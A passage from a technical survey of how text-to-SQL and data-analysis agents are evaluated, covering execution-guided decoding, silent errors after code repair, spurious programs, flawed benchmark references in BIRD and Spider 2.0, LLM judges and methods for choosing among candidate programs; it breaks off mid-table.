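The 83.8% accuracy was the best result on WikiSQL at the time. Most of Coarse2Fine's gain came from testing the filter conditions, and accuracy fell to 80.2% without that test. Testing the choice of aggregate, such as a maximum or a count, added only 0.1 points, presumably because the wrong aggregate usually still returns a number.

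Coarse2Fine's execution errors on WikiSQL fell from 10.7% of questions to 0.01%, while its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. So the method replaced about half of the failed programs with correct ones and the rest with programs that ran but gave wrong answers. If every execution error counts as a failure, the share of questions with a wrong answer that passed the check rose from 10.9% to 16.2%. The sequence-to-sequence parser's execution errors on ATIS fell by 4.2 points, but its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, perhaps because the method could test only its finished programs.

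### When the right answer is empty

Discarding queries that return nothing is a good test of grounding, because a query that looks for a value in the wrong column usually finds no match. But the test fails when the right answer is empty, as it may be for the accountant looking for invoices paid twice. The search then discards the correct query, and any query it keeps is wrong.

How often this happens depends on the questions. Let p be the chance that a program is correct, r the share of questions whose right answer is empty, and q the chance that a wrong program returns nothing. If programs are equally accurate on both sorts of question, the chance that an empty result is correct is

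pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

On BIRD, every reference query returns something, so r is zero and the rule never discards a correct program. But if 70% of programs were correct and a fifth of the wrong ones returned nothing, an empty result would be as likely to be right as wrong once about 9% of questions had an empty answer. Questions with empty answers are probably much more common than that among people who look for duplicate payments, missing records or breaches of a rule.

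Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Memo-SQL* that they could not reproduce the scores of Alpha-SQL, a system that chooses among candidate queries by vote. They found that its evaluation script dropped any query with an empty result and took the most frequent non-empty candidate instead. They question the assumption that an empty result is wrong, since a search for customers who spent more than 1,000 on electronics in 2024 could correctly return nothing if the service had only recently launched.

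Accounts differ on how common it is to treat empty results as errors. *SafeQL* (2026) lists them among the most common execution errors and adds that many text-to-SQL benchmarks count them as errors, although the database raises no error. Yang and colleagues inspected the official BIRD code and several well-known systems and found no filter for empty results.

The rule also misses the same grounding mistake when the query counts rows. Counting the rows where the character is Joyce Jacobs returns one row containing 0, so the query passes. In pandas, the outcome depends on what the program does with the empty table. Taking the first row with `.iloc[0]` raises an exception, `.mean()` gives NaN, and `.sum()` gives a plausible 0.

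When a program returns an empty answer, it is better for the agent to list the column's stored values than to discard the program. The empty answer is more credible if the value the program searched for is among them.

### Sending the error message back

When an agent's code crashes, the error message goes back to the model with the question and the code. The model then rewrites the code until it runs or reaches the limit on attempts. The error message often identifies the fault, information that a decoder cannot use if it only discards failing programs. *LitE-SQL* (2025) reports that this correction improved accuracy in every round on the BIRD benchmark, with the largest gain in the first. In its larger models, references to nonexistent tables almost disappeared.

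The weakness of the procedure is that it stops when the code runs. Suppose a revenue column holds the text values "900", "1,200" and "600", and a program tries to convert them to numbers. Python raises an exception because of the comma in "1,200". One repair removes the comma, and the average is 900. Another tells pandas to turn anything it cannot convert into a missing value:

`pd.to_numeric(df["revenue"], errors="coerce").mean()`

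This line also runs, but it leaves out the largest value and returns 750, so the repair has turned a visible error into a silent one.

Rewriting code that already works is risky too. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) examined a method in which a language model regenerated every query, introducing errors into 8.1% of the correct ones. Another method, which changed queries only in response to signals from execution, repaired 78 queries and damaged four. But it improved correctness the least of the methods tested, presumably because most of the wrong queries produced no such signal.

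### Does the message help?

Each repair uses a model call that could have generated a new program instead. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared these two uses of the same budget. On a set of programming-contest and interview problems, GPT-4 with ten initial programs and one repair of each solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with new programs alone. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many. Diagnosing the faults was a large part of the difficulty. When human programmers explained the faults, the success rate of GPT-4's repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's own explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers' explanations.

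Newer models repair their code more reliably. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four rounds of repair on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Scores rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds. Four of the models also made five independent attempts at each HumanEval problem. For three of them, repair did at least as well as the independent attempts and used fewer tokens. The independent attempts used a more random setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair.

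On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the code refers to something undefined, and 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but gives the wrong output. Even that figure overstates how well a data agent would do, because in both studies the benchmark's own tests revealed that the output was wrong. A data agent has no such test to show that it averaged the wrong column. A model can write its own tests, but if it misread the question, the tests may contain the same mistake.

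*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) comes closer to a data agent's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python to answer 30 questions from datasets published by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In some conditions it also received metadata, a description of the dataset's codes and units. Each condition had 90 runs, three per question:

| Condition | Ran | Correct | Ran but wrong |
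|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, one attempt | 71 | 25 | 46 |
| Metadata, one attempt | 69 | 46 | 23 |
| Metadata, up to three attempts, with error messages | 90 | 69 | 21 |
| Metadata, up to three attempts, without error messages | 87 | 69 | 18 |

In the last condition, when an attempt failed, the system sent the original request again without indicating the failure. The model gave as many correct answers as it did with error messages. Running the code still helped, because that was how the system detected failures, but the content of the error messages made no measurable difference.

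With only 30 questions, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −12 to 13 points. The messages also contained no information about whether a result made sense. In addition, many of the failures were ones that a second attempt can fix by luck. In the single-attempt condition with metadata, 21 programs did not run, and a safety checker had rejected 15 of them for importing `sys`, a standard Python module. The model does not import `sys` every time, so a fresh attempt may well pass. If a model keeps guessing the same wrong column name, fresh attempts will keep failing, so a message that names the column should help more.

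The first two rows show that a successful run is weak evidence of a correct answer. Adding metadata nearly doubled the number of correct answers, mainly by preventing wrong filters, even though slightly fewer programs ran.

Repair also added silent errors, where a program runs but gives a wrong answer. At the first attempt, 70 programs ran, and 15 of them were wrong. The other 20 all ran after repair with error messages, but six of them were wrong, leaving 21 failures, all silent.

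### The compiler study

A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) tested how access to a compiler affects the performance of 16 models on 699 tasks in C. If a program failed to compile, the model received the compiler's message and tried again, for up to five rounds.

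The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. It rose from 92.0% to 99.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and from 18.0% to 97.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3. On the tasks that benefited most, undefined-reference errors fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%. The error messages for both types usually pointed to the faulty line or the missing function.

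Correctness seems to have improved much less, though the evidence is thinner. For most models, the programs resembled the reference solutions about as closely with the compiler as without it, both in wording and on a score meant to capture meaning. But resemblance is a poor measure of correctness when a task has many valid solutions. Kjellberg and colleagues checked by hand whether the programs worked for only three tasks, which gives 48 programs with the compiler and 48 without:

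| Judgment | Without compiler | With compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

They found no significant difference in the number of correct solutions. There were 12 fewer incorrect programs, four more correct ones, and eight more "partly correct" ones, which attempt the task but lack a crucial part. For data analysis, a partly correct program may be worse than an incorrect one, since a user can see that a program has failed to compile but may not notice that it skips a step.

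### Failures that running cannot reveal

The benchmark by Hill and colleagues, which compared SQL and pandas on matched questions, makes it possible to estimate how many failures are silent. They report each model's accuracy a and the share of its programs that raised an exception, e. The silent share of failures is then

(1 − a − e) / (1 − a)

When writing pandas code, GPT-5.1 had an accuracy (a) of 0.634 and an exception rate (e) of 0.040. Its silent share, the fraction of wrong answers that raised no exception, is therefore 0.326 / 0.366, or about 89%. The table applies the same calculation to all nine models. The "ran but wrong" columns give these silent errors as a share of all answers, 1 − a − e.

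| Model | SQL: exceptions | SQL: ran but wrong | SQL: silent share | pandas: exceptions | pandas: ran but wrong | pandas: silent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.3% | 23.2% | 99% | 3.6% | 25.0% | 87% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.7% | 24.2% | 93% | 7.0% | 25.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.9% | 26.0% | 93% | 4.0% | 32.6% | 89% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 1.9% | 26.7% | 93% | 2.2% | 36.6% | 94% |
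| Qwen3-14B | 4.2% | 26.8% | 86% | 19.7% | 30.3% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 26.0% | 84% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 5.4% | 25.8% | 83% | 20.5% | 31.8% | 61% |
| GLM-4-32B | 10.5% | 27.4% | 72% | 12.9% | 28.4% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16.4% | 21.3% | 56% | 9.8% | 23.6% | 71% |

Only the exception rates are published figures. The other columns are calculated from published figures, with every exception counted as a failure. If some programs produced the right answer before they raised an exception, the true silent share is higher. "Wrong" means that a judge model found the result different from the reference, so some of these failures may reflect a vague question or a faulty reference. Empty results count as silent unless the program also raised an exception.

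The silent share can also be written as 1 − e / (1 − a). It rises whenever exceptions fall faster than failures as a whole. This is likely as models improve, because exceptions are easier to eliminate than silent failures. Models can learn valid syntax from any working code, but they can't learn a company's own definitions that way. A program that stops crashing may also still give a wrong answer, which turns a visible failure into a silent one.

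The table mostly supports this. In SQL, every model with fewer exceptions than another also has a higher silent share. The pandas results depart slightly from this pattern in two places. Gemini-2.5-Pro crashes slightly less often than GPT-5.1 but has a lower silent share, and Qwen3-8B crashes slightly less often than the other two Qwen models but also has a lower share. Comparing the two languages within each model is a better test because the model stays the same. For eight of the nine models, the silent share is higher in the language with fewer exceptions, including Gemma-4-26B, which crashes more in SQL. The ninth, GPT-5-Mini, has nearly equal figures in both languages.

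Some of this agreement is arithmetic, because the formula includes the exception rate. The "ran but wrong" columns are more informative. In SQL, these rates stay between 21% and 27% for all nine models, while exception rates range from 0.3% to 16.4%, so models whose code crashed less did not make noticeably fewer silent errors. In pandas, GPT-5-Mini has the lowest exception rate and the highest rate of silent errors. The table compares nine different models at one time, so it cannot show how the share changes between versions of a model.

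Each model in the table had only one attempt, and repair would raise the shares. Qwen3-Coder-30B's pandas programs were correct 60% of the time when they ran. If an agent repaired all the crashes and the repaired programs were correct equally often, accuracy would rise from 47.7% to 60.0%, and silent errors would rise from 31.8% to 40.0% of all answers. Assuming an equal rate is probably optimistic, since 14 of the 20 repaired programs in Necula's test were correct, compared with 55 of the 70 that ran the first time. Agents that work over many steps also mostly fail silently. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), one such agent, DS-STAR, made 405 silent errors across 1,054 tasks and failed to deliver an answer in only 84.

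Execution-guided decoding assumed that a program that cannot run is wrong and that a correct program returns something. The first assumption holds for agents, so it makes sense to run the code and try again when it crashes. The second fails because some questions have empty answers, and because a correct intermediate check can also return nothing. For example, a careful agent may search for duplicate rows before adding up a column, and an empty result means there are none.

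Execution-guided decoding also relied on the assumption that running a candidate leaves the data unchanged, as running a read-only database query does. This assumption fails when an agent works in a Python session that keeps its variables between steps. For example, a block of code might divide a price column by 100 to convert cents to dollars, then crash on a misspelled column name. The model corrects the spelling and runs the whole block again. The second run finishes without an error, but it divides the prices by 100 again, so every price is a hundred times too small.

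## How correct answers are counted

The failure rates given so far depend on comparing a program's result with a reference answer, the program or result that the benchmark treats as correct. This comparison can count a wrong program as a success if it happens to return the reference result, and it may count a correct program as a failure if the reference itself is wrong.

### Right answers from wrong programs

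A spurious program gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, give an example with a table of players:

| Index | Name | Nation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karen Andrew | England | 44 |
| 2 | Daniella Waterman | England | 40 |
| 3 | Christelle Le Duff | France | 33 |
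| 4 | Charlotte Barras | England | 30 |
| 5 | Naomi Thomas | Wales | 25 |

For the question "what nation scored the most points", the expected program returns the nation in the row with the most points, which is England. A program that returns the nation in the row with the smallest index also gives England, because the table lists the players in order of points. Another spurious program looks up Karen Andrew by name and returns her nation. If Andrew and Le Duff exchanged index numbers, the smallest-index program would return France, although the correct answer would still be England.

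Even the expected program depends on how one reads the question. Totalling the points for each nation also gives England, with 114, so one cannot tell from the answer on this table which reading a program follows.

Most programs that reach the right answer are spurious, according to Misra and colleagues. The exhaustive search in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* found an average of about 25,000 programs per question that returned the right answer from a Wikipedia table. Where the researchers had a correct program for comparison, an average of about 3,000 programs were equivalent to it. A language model works from the wording of the question rather than choosing among such programs at random, so its spurious programs are more likely to be near misses, such as a query that omits a filter that would have excluded no rows.

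A program is most likely to be right by chance when there are few possible answers. Goldman and colleagues worked with true-or-false statements about pictures of coloured shapes, where a random program is right half the time. Each statement came with four pictures, so they kept only programs that were right on all four, which cut the chance of a random success from 1/2 to 1/16.

A wrong program can also reach the right answer by chance when the answer is a small number. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) give an example in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, using a medal table and the question "How many nations won more than ten silver medals?" The answer is 5, but 5 is also Japan's rank and appears in three other cells of the table. A wrong program is much less likely to produce a revenue total of 1,284,117.36 by accident, unless it is almost correct.

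Their results also show how often a wrong program can pass a single test. On the picture task, one of their parsers gave the right answer for 90.8% of individual pictures, but its programs were right on all four pictures for only 77.8% of statements. The other 22.2% of its programs were wrong on at least one picture but still gave the right answer for about 59% of their pictures.

### Running candidates on altered data

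The standard remedy is to run each program on several databases. If a wrong program agrees with the reference on one database with probability 0.2, it agrees on three independent ones with probability

0.2³ = 0.008

Suppose that 70% of a system's programs are correct. In a test on one database, 76% of the programs pass, and about 8% of those that pass are wrong. In a test on three databases, about 0.3% of those that pass are wrong.

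This calculation fails if the same error goes undetected on all the databases. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that lacked a required `DISTINCT`, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates. The query passed because the database held no duplicate values. Shuffling the rows would not create any, so the query would also pass on every shuffled copy.

Suppose a tenth of wrong programs contain a mistake that none of the database copies can expose, and each of the rest has a 0.11 probability of agreeing by chance on any one copy. The average probability that a wrong program agrees is still about 0.2 on one copy, but on all three it is about 0.1 instead of 0.008 (0.2 cubed). A fourth copy of the same kind would hardly help, but one containing duplicates would.

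Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, choose databases for the mistakes they can expose. One of their reference queries finds people named Alice who are at least 34:

`SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'`

The method has three steps:

1. Write "neighbour" queries that differ from the reference in one respect. One neighbour has `>` instead of `>=`, another has 33 instead of 34, and another lacks a condition. The average reference has 94 neighbours.
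2. Fill databases with random values of the right types, and add values from the query and close variants of them, such as 34, 35 and "aAlicegg".
3. Keep a database only if it separates the reference from a neighbour that the databases already kept do not.

For example, a database needs a person named Alice who is exactly 34 to distinguish `>=` from `>`. The method kept an average of 42 databases per question from 1,000 random ones for each schema.

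Zhong and colleagues used these suites to rescore 21 systems on Spider's development set, which researchers use for their own tests. The original databases had given false passes on 6.5% of questions on average. On the hardest questions the average was 11.0%, and the worst system had 17.6%. Running the reference queries took about 75 minutes on the full suite and just over a minute on the original databases. A single database generated by the same random process produced the same verdicts for all 21 systems, which suggests that the contents of the data matter more than the number of copies.

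Tests on random data can miss errors too. A query for dogs younger than the average age and one for dogs no older than the average return different results only if some dog is exactly the average age, and random values rarely produce that. Random data can also make a sensible program fail by breaking rules that real data obey. In a table of basketball games, for example, a column that records whether team A won should agree with the scores. If the random values contradict each other, a query that compares the scores will disagree with a reference that reads the column.

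*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces random generation with a search for a small database, with at most five rows in each table, on which two queries give different results. The tool translates the queries into a logical formula that has a solution only if such a database exists. An automated solver looks for a solution, and the tool runs both queries on the resulting database to confirm the difference. Finding such a database took less than four seconds on average. Under this stricter test, the scores of ten systems on BIRD's development set fell by between 9.8 and 13.5 points. On 135 Spider 2.0 questions, GPT-5's score fell from 42.2% to 36.3%. The tool could analyse only about half of the relevant query pairs there, so a complete check might have lowered the score further.

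A difference from the reference is not always a mistake, though. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the differences for the system with the highest official score. The generated query was at fault in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%, while the reference was the main problem in most of the others. If the sample is representative, wrong queries that passed the official test account for only about 3.5 points of that system's 13.5-point drop. All ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference on 36 questions, and the reference was faulty in 31 of them.

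### Altered data without a reference program

These methods need a correct query to run on every new database. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that a system in ordinary use does not have one. Two methods for training semantic parsers come closer to ordinary use, because they start with the right answer on one table but no program.

In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, the researchers made 30 altered versions of a table by drawing new values for each column from its existing ones. They kept sorted columns sorted and made sure that any value the question mentioned was still present. They then chose the five tables whose answers would tell them most about which programs were correct, and asked crowd workers to answer the question again for those five. The workers' answers eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs in the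 cases where the correct ones survived.

In about a fifth of cases, however, they eliminated the correct programs, including 11.3% in which no program survived. Some workers made mistakes, and some tables no longer made sense, with people who died before they were born. Keeping sorted columns sorted also has a drawback. In the table of players, both the index and the points are in order. If both stayed sorted, the first row would always have the most points, and the program that picks the smallest index would never fail.

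Lee and colleagues compare the programs with one another instead of using workers. They collect the programs that return the right answer on the original data, run them on data from other training examples (80 pictures or 40 tables), and find the most common result for each picture or table. A program that differs from the most common result too often is probably spurious, so they remove it. A program written for one table usually refers to columns that another table lacks, so they consistently rename the columns in the program, for example by changing every mention of "Wins" to "Silver".

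The gains were small. On the picture task, the share of statements with the right answer on all four pictures rose from 74.0% to 75.2% for one parser and from 72.5% to 73.7% for another. Accuracy fell in the first trials, and the vote helped only after the researchers enlarged the pool of candidates. The method relies on spurious programs disagreeing with one another. If most candidates share a misreading, the vote removes the correct ones. Voting among an agent's candidate answers carries the same risk.

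A data agent could also use altered copies of the data by making changes whose effect it can predict. In the comparison of SQL and pandas, the manager wanted the average revenue of three customers, excluding trials. If the agent adds a trial customer with a revenue of a million, the average should stay the same. If it changes, the script is not excluding trial customers.

Next the agent adds a customer with a missing plan and a revenue of 200. The SQL query still returns 100, but the pandas result rises from 80 to 120. This shows that the answer depends on a rule nobody has stated, without proving either program wrong. The agent can raise the question with the manager. It can also run two separately written scripts on the same copies. If their results differ, the scripts don't compute the same thing. For either check, the copies should include cases that the original data may lack, such as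 duplicates, ties and values at a threshold.

### When the reference is wrong

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two question sets. One was BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of 498 distinct questions from BIRD's development set. The other consisted of the 121 questions with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 for the Snowflake database service. The audit had three steps:

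1. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model ran test queries against the database and wrote a report on each question and its reference.
2. Two of the researchers separately checked every item that the agent had flagged, and the whole team settled their disagreements.
3. The researchers looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included the errors from an earlier audit.

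Researchers found flaws in 263 BIRD items (52.8%) and 76 Spider 2.0-Snow items (62.8%). The most common cause in both sets was a poor understanding of the data or the schema. For example, several BIRD reference queries left out a condition that separates schools from school districts, and another used a column that includes kindergarten to answer a question about grades 1 to 12. In Spider 2.0-Snow, one query gave latitude and longitude to a function in the wrong order, and four left out almost all of the last day in a date range because the range ended at midnight at the start of that day.

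The researchers confirmed 83% of the agent's flags on BIRD and 89% on Spider. They did not check unflagged items as closely, so they may have missed some errors. But their definition of a flaw was broad and included ambiguous questions and unspecified output formats. In seven Spider questions, a system had to delete quotation marks from its results to pass, although the question did not mention them. The Spider 2.0 team revised its references in October 2025, after the version that the audit covered.

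Other estimates for BIRD's full development set are lower. *SALUS* (2026), an automated auditing method, found annotation errors in about 37% of the items (and 27% for the original Spider). *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 items by hand, about 27% of the set, and Hu and colleagues corrected 17% for BIRD-Python. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), GPT-5.4 labeled only 10.5% of the references as wrong.

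The range probably reflects different standards more than different questions. Jin and colleagues also found that 48 of 100 items sampled at random from the full development set needed correction, close to their rate for Mini-Dev.

Benchmarks for multi-step agents have similar defects. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, found reference tables with duplicated rows and values that no reasonable query could produce. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 defects that the makers of ScienceAgentBench have confirmed, including scoring code that rejects correct solutions.

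### What corrected references do to scores

Jin and colleagues ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions of their 100-item sample. The agents' scores changed by between −7% and +31% relative to their original scores. The largest gain was for CHESS, which rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first. The largest loss was for SFT CodeS-15B, which fell from 56% to 52%. On average, 16.4 items per agent changed from fail to pass, and 8.0 changed from pass to fail.

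Some of the gain came from clearer instructions. The researchers corrected 19 questions, 17 of BIRD's hints and 41 reference queries, and the agents received the corrected questions and hints. In six cases they also changed the data to expose wrong queries. To answer one question, an agent must find the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, and the lap times are stored as text. A query that sorted them as text had still found the right driver, so the researchers added a lap of 11:00.365. As text, this comes before any time that starts with a 2, so the query no longer finds the right driver.

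Correcting the sample changed the ranking of the agents substantially. The ranking on the uncorrected sample closely matched the ranking on the full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected sample was only 0.32. With 16 agents, a rough 95% interval for the latter runs from −0.2 to 0.7, so the uncorrected ranking may still carry some information, but it is a poor basis for choosing a system. *SALUS* offers the rule of thumb that errors in BIRD's development set make any gap of up to 5.09 points between two systems unreliable.

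It may seem that if 52.8% of a benchmark's items are flawed, no system can score above 47.2%. This would be true only if every flaw turned a correct result into a failure, and there are three reasons why it may not:

- **A faulty reference can return the right result.** One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference contains a condition that the database misreads, so it fails to exclude a normal value. On BIRD's data, it returns the same date as a correct query.
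- **A system can make the annotator's mistake.** SFT CodeS-15B had passed two counting questions because it left out `DISTINCT`, as the reference did. It lost both after the correction.
- **A system can choose the annotator's reading of an ambiguous question.** It then passes even though another reading would be just as reasonable.

Only 52 items in the 100-item sample needed no correction, yet CHESS scored 62% on the original version, so it must have passed at least ten of the flawed items.

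The highest score a perfect system could reach depends on how often the reference result differs from every defensible answer. Klopfenstein and colleagues offer a rough guess for BIRD, where at least nine of their ten systems failed each of 294 questions out of 1,533. If incorrect reference results caused most of these failures, a perfect system could not score much above 80%. They did not check all 294 questions, and some may just be hard.

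### Rules for matching results

Even with a correct reference, someone has to decide how similar two results must be. BIRD's rule compares sets of rows. A program P passes against a reference Q on database D if, for every row r,

r ∈ P(D) ⇔ r ∈ Q(D)

A set has no order and no repeated members, so a program that should rank five cities passes even if it puts them in the wrong order or lists each one three times. But a program fails if it returns the answer in a different form from the reference. In one example from *NL2SQLBench* (2026), a question asks for the names of cards but the reference returns their ID numbers, so a program that returns the names fails.

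Each matching rule has its own errors:

| Rule | A wrong program can pass if it | A right program can fail if it |
|---|---|---|
| Same clauses in the query | takes a column from the wrong table | uses `MAX` where the reference sorts and takes the first row |
| Same set of rows | repeats rows or puts them in the wrong order | returns 0.83 where the reference has 83% |
| Same rows, harmless extra columns allowed | puts the rows in the wrong order | treats missing values differently, even if the question allows it |

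The first rule was Spider's official metric. Zhong and colleagues tested it with some adjustments and found that it rejected correct queries on 2.6% of questions on average, and on 8.1% for the worst-affected system. The third rule comes from *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark in which systems can ask the user for clarification. This rule ignores column names and column order but counts any disagreement about missing values as a failure. If the manager in the earlier example asked for a list of customers who are not on trials, the SQL and pandas filters would return different lists, and only the one that matched the reference would pass.

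The rule for counting an answer as correct can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of model. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, a rule that required identical results accepted 54.2% of BIRD answers. GPT-5.4, given the question, the hint and both queries, accepted about 73% of the BIRD answers it could decide on.

### Models as judges

A model judge can recognize that 0.83 and 83% are the same number, but it also makes errors, and the evidence on how many is mixed. For *AgentNLQ* (2026), two people checked a judge's verdicts on 235 BIRD questions and agreed with about 98% of them. The judge rejected no correct answers and passed four of the 78 wrong ones. If a judge passed wrong answers at that rate, a true failure rate of 35% would appear as about 33%.

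Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, found a much worse judge in a working system. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, so a score of 0 means agreement is at chance level and 1 means it is perfect.

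| Judge | Items | κ |
|---|---|---|
| AgentNLQ's judge, given the reference result | 235 BIRD questions | about 0.96 |
| gpt-4o-mini | selected for disagreement | 0.04 |
| gpt-4o-mini | random sample | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96 cases | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 cases | 0.71 |
| Three strong judges, when unanimous | 89.7% of cases | 0.79 |

On the cases selected for disagreement, gpt-4o-mini rejected 77.1% of the answers that people had judged faithful to the question (calculated from the published counts). Combining it with a stronger judge gave worse agreement than using the stronger judge alone.

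A judge has an easier task when it is given a correct result, since it only has to compare two tables. In a working system there is no correct result to compare against, so the judge has to decide what the question means, which is the same problem the program's author faced. The AgentNLQ figure may also be somewhat too favorable, because the people who checked the verdicts were on the team that built the system and were reviewing the judge's decisions instead of grading the answers from scratch.

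Asking an LLM judge to be more suspicious can make its verdicts less accurate. *The Stochastic Shift* reports that a judge told to invent a counterexample rejected about 32% of correct queries. A language model can make up a database and claim that two queries give different results on it without checking, whereas Klopfenstein and colleagues' tool runs both queries before it reports a difference.

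### Checking the computation as well as the answer

Another approach compares how a program reached its result. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, define the correct-answer, invalid-trace rate as the share of correct answers whose recorded computation fails a set of checks:

CAIT = N(correct answer and invalid trace) / N(correct answer)

The checks compare the filters, joins, grouping and other operations with those in the reference query. In an experiment with three ways of prompting the model, the rate was between 45.8% and 59.1%.

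This is weak evidence that half of all correct answers are spurious. The experiment used 100 questions and one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered only 20 to 24 of them correctly under each prompt. The 95% interval for the lowest rate runs from 25.6% to 67.2%. The checker also rejects some valid rewrites because it cannot prove they are equivalent to the reference. The questions came from BIRD Mini-Dev, so a correct computation could also fail the checks because it differed from a faulty reference. By comparison, the test suites for Spider, which ran the queries instead of comparing their structure, found false passes on 6.5% of questions.

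Rerunning an agent's program on well-chosen altered copies of the data can expose errors that a single run hides, because a wrong program will give a different result on some database. But this testing also requires the program to read everything it needs from the data, and programs often don't when an agent works in steps. For example, an agent might print the table of players, see that Karen Andrew has the most points, and then write code that looks up her nation by name. The answer is right, and the steps together are a reasonable way to find it, but the saved script is the spurious program from the start of this section and will still look up Karen Andrew when it is run on next season's table.

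## Choosing among several candidate programs

An agent in use has no reference answer to expose a spurious script, but it can easily write more programs for the same question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt may be right where the first was wrong. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that one OpenAI model solved 47.0% of the HumanEval problems with a single attempt, while at least one of 100 attempts was right for 92.1%.

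The agent then has to choose the right program without knowing the answer. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 established the procedures that agents still use, although newer models have since scored higher.

### Voting on results

Two programs can look different and compute the same thing, so a vote on the text of the code would split the right answer's support. MBR-Exec, the method that Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, compares what the programs return:

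1. Sample a set of programs for the question.
2. Run each program on the available inputs. The correct outputs are not needed.
3. Give each pair of programs a loss ℓ of 0 if they return the same result on every input, and 1 otherwise.
4. Choose the program with the smallest total loss. In a tie, take the one to which the model gave the highest probability.

In symbols, the chosen program is

p̂ = argmin<sub>p</sub> Σ<sub>p′</sub> ℓ(p, p′)

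The method treats a program that crashes as different from all the others, even those that also crash. For a question about a database, the only input is usually the database itself, so the method picks the most common result. With 25 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's Codex models on Spider from 48.5% to 63.6%.

In the three-customer example, five programs that compute average revenue excluding trials might return 80, 80, 80, 100 and 100. The vote picks 80, which reflects how the model most often treats a missing plan. That may have little to do with what the manager wanted.

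### Agreement with generated tests

CodeT also asks the model for tests, each consisting of an input and the output it expects. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group S gets the score

f(S) = (number of programs) × (number of tests they pass)

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the task of squaring a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, which gives them a score of 6 (two programs times three tests). A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores only 4 and ranks lower. On HumanEval, this method raised the accuracy of the model above from 47.0% to 65.8%, compared with 55.1% for grouping programs by output alone.

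The method's stated assumptions are that the model samples programs and tests independently and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. Both are doubtful when a question is easy to misread. Suppose that seven of ten programs keep customers with a missing plan and three drop them. The model writes five tests with no missing plans, which all ten programs pass, three tests that expect such customers to be kept, and one that expects them to be dropped. The seven programs pass eight tests each and score 7 × 8 = 56, while the three pass six each and score 3 × 6 = 18. The majority's lead grows from about 2.3 to 1 in a plain vote to about 3.1 to 1, although the tests contain no new information about what the manager meant.

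The procedure remains in use. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) runs CodeT as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses the agreement rule to discard faulty tests.

### Learned verifiers

A verifier is any test, model or rule that accepts or rejects a candidate. Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, trained a verifier model about 0.5% of the size of the model that wrote the programs. It estimates the probability that a program is correct from the question, the program and its result. LEVER multiplies this estimate by the probability that the larger model assigned to the program when generating it, then adds up the products for all programs that return the same result.

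One of their illustrations asks how many students are between 20 and 30 years old:

| Program | Result | Generation probability | Verifier's estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
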